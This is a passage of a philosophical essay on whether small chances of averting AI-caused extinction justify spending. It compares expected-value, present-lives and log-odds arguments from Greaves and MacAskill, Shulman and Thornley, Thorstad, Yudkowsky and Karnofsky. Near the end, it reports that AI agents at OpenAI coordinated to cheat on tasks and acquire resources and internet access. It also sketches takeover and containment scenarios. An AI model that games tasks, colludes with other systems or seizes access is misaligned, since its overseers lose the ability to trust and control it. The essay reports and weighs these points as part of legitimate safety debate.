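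Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances are not so small when a whole society acts. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, although the risk of dying on such a ride is about one in a million, and $1 billion spent on AI safety has ten times that chance of averting catastrophe. A philanthropist who gives $10,000 has only a 1 in 10 billion chance. (The paper gives the total spending as $10 billion here, but the 1 in 10 billion figure is correct only for the $1 billion it uses elsewhere.) Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any everyday decision depends on odds this small. They tentatively trust the judgment that society should act, and distrust the discomfort people feel about an individual acting on such odds.

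Yudkowsky likewise judged whole projects rather than each donation to them. But the reply works only because the program has a respectable chance of success, so it can't be used to defend a program whose total chance is 1 in 300 billion.

The strong form also needs a moral premise, that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Many people deny this because nobody would be around to be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an AI that took over might fill the future with conscious digital beings, and it would matter how well their lives went. This argument avoids the premise about nonexistence, but it assumes that digital beings could be conscious.

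### Counting only people alive now

The modest form of the view needs neither premise. If a project costs $100 million and lowers the risk of everyone's death by one in a million, then in expectation it saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $12,500 a life.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is equivalent to $100 million for a reduction of 1 in a million. On their figures, AI safety costs about three times as much per present life saved as bednets do, and it becomes thousands of times better than bednets only when future people count. Someone who cares only about people alive today would need to think the money buys more than three times as much safety as Greaves and MacAskill assume before moving it from bednets to AI.

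The next table keeps the cost at $100 million and varies the odds. The last column uses the 10^16 future lives from Bostrom's first calculation.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Present lives saved | Cost per present life | Cost per life, counting the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $125 | $0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $12,500 | $0.01 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $12.5 million | $10 |
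| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $12.5 billion | $10,000 |

If the project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it is an excellent use of money under both the modest and strong forms of the view. At 1 in a trillion, it is absurd for someone who counts only present lives, but a supporter of the strong form would still calculate a lower cost per expected life saved than the modest form gives for a project with a one-in-a-million chance. The modest form needs no special rule to exclude minute chances, because 8 billion lives are not enough to make up for such odds.

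The table assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. If it came in 80 years, most people alive today would have died of something else, and preventing it would do much less for them.

Governments already have a method for decisions of this kind. When an American agency considers a safety rule, it estimates how much citizens will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

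In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's published estimates to derive a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

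Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the decade, including disease surveillance, vaccine development, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Their calculation for the United States is as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
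2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. The calculation excludes benefits to people in other countries. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, the $11.8 million figure and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

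The argument holds even if the package has a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether a global catastrophe occurs, but not if the odds are much worse. On the cautious assumptions, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600, to break even. If it lowered the risk by only one in a million, it would cost $400 billion and yield benefits worth $646 million.

Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety work. By their method, spending that much would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by roughly 1 in 65,000 over the decade. A skeptic who thinks safety research will almost certainly fail could therefore still support funding it.

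The weak step is the estimate of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds consistent with the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This explains what the estimate means but gives no evidence for it. A reduction of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems plausible for a program of this size. A reduction of 0.5 points, their preferred figure, is more than a quarter of that risk, which is much harder to believe.

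Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for preferring the modest form of the argument. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for safety. Voters would throw out a government that tried this. They therefore say that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it supports more spending on preventing catastrophes but also many measures that no democracy would accept.

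### The price of a pint

Dylan Balfour, a philosopher at Edinburgh, turns this complaint into a story in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A descendant of Blaise Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger asks him for a pint. The stranger has no magical powers, only a pile of papers on existential risk. He says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also makes vaccines, and that it needs £2 more to pay its electricity bill and finish the one that works.

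Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-a-billion chance of the plague and, if it happens, a 1-in-a-million chance that the rest of the story is true. The chance that the whole story is true is therefore 1 in a quadrillion, or 10^-15. But after reading the papers, he believes that 10^16 people could live on Earth, the same number as in Bostrom's first calculation, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

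Pascal tries to get out of paying by saying that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. But that only divides the benefit by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue gives 200), so he pays.

A committed supporter of the strong form could have sent the £2 to an AI safety group instead. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, each dollar lowers the risk by 10^-14, ten times as much as buying the pint does. The commenter on Wiblin's 2015 post had this better bet in mind when he doubted that one should always refuse a mugging. Pascal can therefore refuse the stranger, but for a reason most people would find odd. They think the stranger's story gives him no reason to pay at all, whereas Pascal refuses only because he has a better use for the money.

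The modest form does better, but not decisively. With only 8 billion lives at stake, a chance of 10^-15 saves 0.000008 lives in expectation, so the pint costs £250,000 per life. That is far more than bednets cost per life saved, but well below what the US Department of Transportation will pay, so an official who used the department's figure and believed Pascal's probabilities would have to buy the pint. The sensible response is that Pascal's probabilities are far too high. If he lowers them by a factor of a thousand, the cost rises to £250 million per life, and the stranger can't compensate by promising to save more people, because there are only 8 billion to save.

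Balfour's stranger then argues that every action has some effect on the chance of extinction, so Pascal must think about extinction whenever he does anything. If Pascal drives to a shop near an embassy, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal responds by imagining that the shop near the embassy has calm blue packaging and its rival has bright orange, and that a politician who shops among orange packets might make a rash decision. He suggests that such possibilities balance out, so he can ignore them. The stranger replies that they won't balance exactly, and that with so many lives at stake the smallest difference is decisive.

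### Help that might be harm

Pascal's suggestion becomes a serious objection when applied to safety work, because even 10^16 lives at stake can't justify a project that is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the unforeseeable effects of choosing one shop over another cancel out, because nobody has any reason to think that either choice is safer for humanity. But they think spending on AI safety is different, because the people doing it are trying to make AI safer, and it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that they are no more likely to succeed than to do damage.

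That is a fair but weak presumption, as asteroid defense shows. A technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for this reason. Greaves and MacAskill give another example. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have donated to the spread of Christianity by force, not knowing how much science would come to matter. They reply that a person can only act on the evidence available at the time, and that a reasonable estimate already allows for what one may have missed. This reply defends the donor's rationality but doesn't make the donation any less harmful, and Greaves and MacAskill list our ignorance of distant effects among the weakest points in their case.

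How much the objection matters depends on whether the argument counts only present people or future people too. Suppose that spending $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of deciding whether there is a catastrophe, and that if it does decide, it has a 51% chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 49% chance of causing it. The net reduction in risk is 2% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 5 million. This saves an expected 1,600 lives at $625,000 each if we count only present people, so the money should go to bednets instead. If we count 10^14 future people, the expected number of lives saved rises to 20 million, at $50 each, and the project still looks excellent.

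Under the strong form, people should therefore stake a billion dollars on the difference between 51% and 49%, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is 49%, then by the same multiplication the project is a disaster. Supporters of the modest form can say that the evidence is too poor and spend the money on something else.

### High risk and the value of reducing it

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows that when future people count, a higher chance of catastrophe does not always make preventing it more valuable. Pessimism about AI may therefore not strengthen either form of the argument, even though it seems to.

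His simplest model, which comes from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. It also assumes that an action today can lower the risk only in the present century, by a fraction f.

Let F be the expected value of the future once humanity has got through the present century, with that century included. Humanity gains v for the century and then faces the same prospects again if it survives the next one, so

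F = v + (1 − r)F, which gives F = v/r.

Lowering this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of surviving it by fr. The value of doing so is

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. No action confined to this century can be worth more than one century of human life, since it can at most eliminate the century's risk.

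If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes it less valuable. A reduction of d is worth d × v/r, so removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

This greatly weakens the strong form. Suppose that each century contains 10 billion lives and that the total risk of extinction is 20% a century. Then F, the expected number of future lives, is 50 billion, only about six times the present population. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion, which lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, now saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That makes it twice as cost-effective as bednets, down from at least 4,000 times.

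The modest form of the argument, which counts only people now alive, avoids this problem and is stronger when the risk is higher. Halving a 20% risk of imminent extinction would save 800 million of these people in expectation, while halving a 2% risk would save 80 million. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous therefore has a good reason to argue from the interests of people now alive.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and the gains are useful but far from astronomical in each case. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is worth 100v, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

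The enormous values return if humanity is in a dangerous period that will end, after which the risk will stay low, because surviving this century may then lead to a long and safe future. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
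|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper's text gives 160 for two centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16. The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy the time they have.

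Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high now usually blame powerful technology, and later technology will be more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully, using an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the dangers people fear most come from technology, and that the model assumes societies will spend what they should.

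Thorstad does not address the possibility that matters most here, which is that an advanced AI with good goals might itself keep humanity safe from later dangers. Solving the safety problem would then end the dangerous period. He mentions this in a note but says the questions it raises are too difficult for the paper. This is a serious gap if his conclusion is meant to apply to AI safety, although anyone who fills it has to defend a further claim about what such a system would do.

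Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom raises the same question. If the risk of extinction is constant, it must be below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries. At 20% a century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting that long, so preventing one catastrophe saves far fewer than 10^16 lives.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting that long once it gets through this century, Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a 1-in-100-million reduction in risk falls to one million, which is still a great many for so small a reduction.

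Another part of the reply is that even a constant risk may be lower than people suppose. The economist Nicholas Stern put it at 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last another 1,000 years on average at Stern's figure, and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which is much closer to the optimistic answer than the roughly 1,800 years they would get by averaging the two risks.

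The same kind of averaging can support the strong form even when the risk will probably stay at 20%. Suppose a person gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table, where the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever. For this person, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries of human life instead of 0.1, and almost all of that value comes from the unlikely best case.

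## The view that any gain in the odds counts

Someone deciding whether to join the safety effort can ask how much they would add to it, whatever its overall prospects. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) asks this about mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced his move into AI safety just after receiving a Fields Medal, had invited him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers doesn't know how worried he should be, and Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians can. But Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, and that this is surely worth doing.

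This argument works whether extinction is likely or unlikely. But the 0.1% reduction is only an assumption, and it is generous if it means a tenth of a percentage point, since Shulman and Thornley hoped for that much from a package of measures costing up to $400 billion.

Yudkowsky had defended a much gloomier version four years earlier, in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, published on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give advanced AI goals compatible with human welfare) or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that improves those odds adds dignity even if everyone still dies.

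Yudkowsky's pessimism was evidently sincere, though readers wondered how much of the post he meant. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish reported hearing him say basically all of it on other days, and thought that perhaps only the "MIRI announces" part was a joke. MIRI later quoted his remark from late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

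### Counting in bits

If the chance of survival is p, the odds of survival are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of 0. A 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999 and log odds of about −10.

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore worth about one bit, as is raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 17.

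| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A little calculus gives the general rule. Using natural logarithms, the log odds are L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Then dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)), and turning this over gives

dp/dL = p(1 − p).

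A small gain in the log odds of survival, L, raises the probability of survival, p, by about p(1 − p) times that gain. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so the same gain in log odds raises p about 250 times as much in the first case. A graph of p against L is an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was so near the bottom of the curve that doubling its chances would take them "from 0% to 0%".

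The measure helps people with very different expectations compare how much progress has been made. A commenter who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims liked it for this reason. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and a major discovery lowers their estimates to 10% and 98%. The risk falls by 10 percentage points for one and 1 point for the other, but the gains in bits are similar, about 1.2 and 1.0. Another reader compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark, where finding the first digit is worth 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten.

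The same discussion produced a model in which people who disagree about how hard the alignment problem is can still agree exactly on what the research is worth. Suppose alignment research succeeds if its quality exceeds a threshold T, and its possible quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean m and scale s. The log odds of success are then (m − T)/s. Raising the mean by d adds d/s to the log odds, however high T is.

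The result depends on the curve used. With a normal distribution, raising the mean by one standard deviation adds 2.4 bits if the chance of success starts at 50%, but 4.1 bits if it starts at 0.13%. The model also assumes that the same research helps equally whether the problem is easy or hard. A technique that controls a mildly deceptive AI may be useless against a very capable one, in which case the optimist and the pessimist will also disagree about its value in bits.

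### When log odds and survival conflict

A person with one settled estimate of the chance of survival would choose the same projects whether they maximized that chance or its log odds, because one rises whenever the other does. The choices can differ when the person is unsure how hard the problem is and averages the gains over several possible levels of difficulty.

Someone might be 90% sure that alignment is very hard, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and otherwise think it is moderately hard, with a 50% chance. Project A adds two bits, but only if the problem is very hard. Project B adds one bit, but only if the problem is moderately hard.

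| | Survival if very hard (90% likely) | Survival if moderate (10% likely) | Average gain in log odds | Gain in overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.1% | 50% | none | none |
| Project A | 0.4% | 50% | 1.8 bits | 0.27 points |
| Project B | 0.1% | 67% | 0.1 bits | 1.67 points |

Project A is 18 times better by average log odds, but project B adds six times as much to the chance of survival. Project B would still add more if the person gave the moderate case only a 2% chance. A commenter on the post made the more general objection that someone who cares about expected value should look for actions that work if their pessimism is mistaken, because that is where the chance of survival is easiest to raise.

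Another commenter pointed out that maximizing average log odds could make a person avoid information. Suppose humanity's chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, so the overall chance is 0.55%. Averaging the log odds of the two possibilities gives the log odds of a 0.32% chance, so finding out which is true would lower the expected score without making anyone less safe.

One participant in the thread defended log odds as only a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, and would do better to increase it a fraction at a time. Likewise, people who expect many more opportunities to improve humanity's position should collect gains that multiply, though the probability of survival is what counts in the end. This is a reasonable defense of a rule of thumb. Ten gains of one bit each would turn a 0.1% chance into an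 even one. But as a critic noted, anyone who expects those gains should already be more hopeful. Yudkowsky expected only a few more bits, along with more bad news.

He didn't use log odds to decide how hard to work, either. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort matters more where the curve is steeper. This is the p(1 − p) rule, which someone trying to maximize survival would follow.

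### Why Yudkowsky changed the goal

People who want only to win may stop trying if they expect to lose. A commenter sympathetic to Yudkowsky described three ways around this. They can change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that they will probably succeed, or adopt a goal they can reach. Falsely believing in success is more dangerous than adopting a new goal, because it affects their other beliefs and leads to bad predictions. With the new goal, they would take mostly the same actions as before, and they can make progress on it even if they are losing.

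Yudkowsky also warned against building plans on convenient assumptions. A researcher whose scheme works only if some unlikely claim is true may reason that everyone is doomed if it is false, so they might as well assume it. Yudkowsky replied that people seldom stop at one such assumption. If they make three, each 10% likely, they are planning for a situation with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something unexpectedly went right and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use it.

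This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the case for project B. Someone who gives a moderate problem a 10% chance and counts it at 10% has assumed nothing false. To dismiss such hopes, Yudkowsky needs his further claim that if a scheme in a field like this seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%. He gave no record of past schemes to support this. In 2013 he had warned against pushing estimates down until they sound properly skeptical, and lowering 40% to 0% looks uncomfortably similar.

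Yudkowsky's remaining concern was that, to people desperate because everyone seems about to die, almost any act that might help can seem justified. He compared this to robbing a bank to feed the poor, which looks like a good plan only if one ignores the damage robberies do to banks and to trust. He expected unethical plans for saving the world to fail for similar reasons, and he saw no point in giving up his ethics for a plan that wouldn't work. One reader objected that people should break ethical rules if doing so would raise the chance of survival by even 1 in 100,000.

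Measuring gains in log odds does not rule out desperate acts. Adding 1 in 100,000 to the chance of survival is worth almost nothing in bits when that chance is 50%, but a full bit when it is only 1 in 100,000. A desperate act therefore scores better as the chance of survival falls. The only safeguard is Yudkowsky's belief that such acts backfire.

### Playing to win

Ladish accepted the aim of maximizing log odds, at least for the sake of argument, but found "dying with dignity" a depressing way to describe it. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will nearly always lose. A better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play so as to win if one turns up.

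He recognized that this could encourage the convenient assumptions Yudkowsky warned about, and he answered that a player who can't find an out should look for one instead of pretending to have it. He also thought any successful plan would need several things to go right. Someone can sensibly work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen, because survival depends on it either way.

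If Yudkowsky's measure is averaged over different possibilities, the strategy he recommended isn't quite the same as Ladish's, though Ladish believed the two differed only in mood. A card player, who cares only about winning, would choose project B, since the moderate case is where the game can be won. Someone maximizing average log odds would choose project A. The card player also has an easier task. With two winning cards among 40 unseen ones, the chance of drawing one next is 5%, while nobody knows the possible outcomes for AI or their odds. Ladish made a similar point, and said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time searching for them.

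In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky replied that humanity is above the bottom of the curve. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field barely grew and made no surprising discoveries. At 10%, one more bit, which doubles the odds, adds about 8 percentage points, about 80 times what it adds at 0.1%.

He imagined companies first building AI of roughly human ability that does what its makers intend. This might be easy, particularly if trainers reward the right behavior and use simple checks, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous. Large numbers of these safe systems could then help with the more dangerous ones that follow. They might find a cheap and general method of alignment, or demonstrate the danger in a way that persuades governments to act. They might also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain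 even very capable AI.

Karnofsky considered three main objections: AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has a safe human-level system, human-level ability might bring ambitious aims, and a few hostile systems might defeat many friendly ones. He thought each less than 50% likely. If each had a 49% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 13% chance that all three were wrong. Karnofsky didn't make this calculation, and it leaves out any danger he didn't list, but it shows that his figure doesn't require great optimism about any single point.

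He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire", but said that most successful human efforts look like one up close. Even a bed net with large holes may prevent malaria. A reader was less comforted, because the people who introduce powerful technologies have rarely foreseen their effects, as with social media. The reader thought a good outcome would require people to get radically better at controlling technology, which wouldn't happen by luck.

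The disagreement affects what people should work on. Karnofsky thought that those who expect to need a miracle tend to value only buying time and finding brilliant researchers. If the odds are better, ordinary work such as security, standards, and building good relations with regulators and the public is worth more. He suspected that some researchers liked the view that a miracle is needed because it excused them from the duller jobs.

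### Yudkowsky in 2013 and 2022

In 2013 Yudkowsky rejected arguments that multiply a tiny chance by an enormous payoff. By 2022 he appeared to be using the same reasoning when he urged people to keep working on AI safety even though survival was, in his words, 0% likely.

A defender argued that the old rule was only for choosing the best of the available projects, so it still applied when every option was bad and was not a reason to give up. The defender thought that odds of 1 in 100 would be far too good to abandon, but accepted that hard work would not be worth doing if it only multiplied an unimaginably small chance by five.

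This removes the formal contradiction. But in 2013 Yudkowsky could avoid relying on tiny chances because he expected larger ones to be available, and by 2022 he no longer expected that. The defender's last example also shows that log odds can't replace that reason. Multiplying the odds by five adds 2.3 bits however small the odds are, so if doing that is sometimes worthless, bits alone don't justify the work. The obvious candidate for what does is the size of the stakes, which is the fallback argument. Yudkowsky might say instead that a species that tries has died better than one that doesn't, whatever the result. That is a coherent value, but many people who want to prevent extinction don't share it.

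His ban on convenient assumptions, at least, continues his earlier complaint about people who stop responding to evidence.

### What MIRI has said since

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave a plainer reason to continue. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent extinction, but saw a "glimmer of hope" in politicians' and the public's new attention to the danger. It therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wrote that these efforts also seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. This reasoning follows Yudkowsky's 2013 rule, but without his earlier expectation that one of the options would be good.

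Some people disagreed with the change. A MIRI staff member argued in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which makes their failure weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the organization was increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and "relatively speaking" more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) then said the goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide, because nothing less would be enough. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

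That last claim is conditional, so it doesn't give an overall chance of survival. If survival depends almost entirely on an agreement, the overall chance is roughly the chance of getting one that works. A campaign that raised this chance from 2% to 4% would gain about one bit, and would increase the chance of survival by far more than a one-bit gain starting from 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, made the same kind of claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The introduction to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, describes extinction as almost certain if humanity stays on its present path. A review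 in Lawfare judged the thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Yudkowsky has been blunter in conversation. The New York Times reported in 2025, in a profile called *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, that when he first met the reporter, he said there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. If everyone else faces the same danger, humanity has a 0.5% chance of survival, and one more bit would in expectation save about 40 million people now alive. So even someone this pessimistic can make Gowers's argument, if they can find a project that would add a bit.

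Yudkowsky and Soares's book nevertheless has a chapter called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, was less optimistic about turning things around than they seemed to be in that chapter.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked a year since the book's publication by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They described how AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, which counts against Karnofsky's hope that simple checks might be enough. They asked readers to pass the book on because "we need all hands on deck". Gowers used the same phrase a month later to describe Tsimerman's reason for recruiting mathematicians.

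## May a small chance be ignored?

Gowers's figure of eight million lives comes from multiplying a small chance by a very large number of people. So does the 40 million lives that, by Yudkowsky's figures, one more bit would save. Anyone who refuses to multiply the two needs a rule for when multiplying is allowed, and a good rule is surprisingly hard to write.

### The rule and the reasons for it

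The simplest rule is small-probability discounting, which sets every probability below a chosen cutoff to zero before calculating expected value. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth nothing, although its expected value without discounting is 400,000 lives.

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that people must treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith, in 2014, and Bradley Monton, in 2019, revived the idea. Monton thinks people should ignore small enough chances, while Smith claims only that they may.

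Monton's reason is that people live only once. The usual defense of expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will get an average result close to the expected value. Nobody lives long enough for this to work with tiny chances. A person who took a separate one-in-a-billion gamble every day for 80 years would have a 99.997% chance of winning nothing. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* replies that this is a better reason in selfish choices than in moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on countless people, whose gambles can average out even if one person's can't. The reply is less helpful with extinction, which can happen only once and so leaves no series of results to average. But many people's small chances of preventing one catastrophe may still add up to a large chance.

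Smith argues that people may ignore outcomes whose probability is nearly zero, as well as those whose probability is exactly zero. Nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a usable norm has to allow some margin of error. Wilkinson objects that the new norm needs a margin too. If people may ignore anything below some small number ε, then by the same reasoning they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith avoids this by letting the cutoff vary. When the options have finitely many possible outcomes, he prefers to set it below the probability of the least likely one. But then an ordinary long shot never falls below the cutoff, so his version doesn't help someone who wants to refuse one.

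Most people probably just feel that acting on a minute chance is silly. Wilkinson distrusts that feeling because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1% risk as no risk are unlikely to have reliable feelings about a one-in-a-million chance.

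### Where to put the cutoff

In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is so low that the stranger's story from Balfour's pub could not be ignored.

Any cutoff produces strange comparisons between chances just above and just below it. If the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, then a 1-in-9,999 chance of saving one person is better than a 1-in-10,001 chance of saving 8 billion. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that a cutoff doesn't even get rid of objectionable long shots. Someone with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 must still give up any certain good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which seems hardly less reckless than doing so for a 1-in-100,000 chance. A vague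 cutoff, like the height at which a person becomes tall, would spare its defenders from naming a number, but a funder with a borderline project would still not know whether to count its benefits in full or not at all.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that a person who treats small risks as zero is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same small risk.

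A critic who uses a cutoff to dismiss a researcher's tiny chance of preventing extinction must also ignore a company's equally tiny chance of causing it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1-in-20,000 chance that its next model will kill everyone. If chances below 1 in 10,000 may be ignored, the company may release the model for the smallest profit, even though the expected number of deaths is 400,000. If a thousand releases each carry the same independent risk, the chance that one of them kills everyone is about 5%.

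### One event or many

Whether a chance falls below the cutoff can depend on how someone describes it. Suppose the safety effort has a 10% chance of success. It might succeed through a treaty or a technical discovery, in any of ten countries, during any of the next 1,000 weeks. That makes 20,000 ways to succeed, with an average probability of 1 in 200,000. A person who lists them separately and applies a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 could conclude that success is impossible. Ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes doesn't help, because people can divide up states just as finely.

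Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, but don't endorse it. A person ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the very best outcomes, whose combined probability is below the cutoff, and does the same with the very worst. The outcomes set aside matter only for breaking ties. In the example, the 20,000 ways to succeed are about equally good, so they rank together with a combined probability of 10%, and nearly all of that 10% remains after the discounting.

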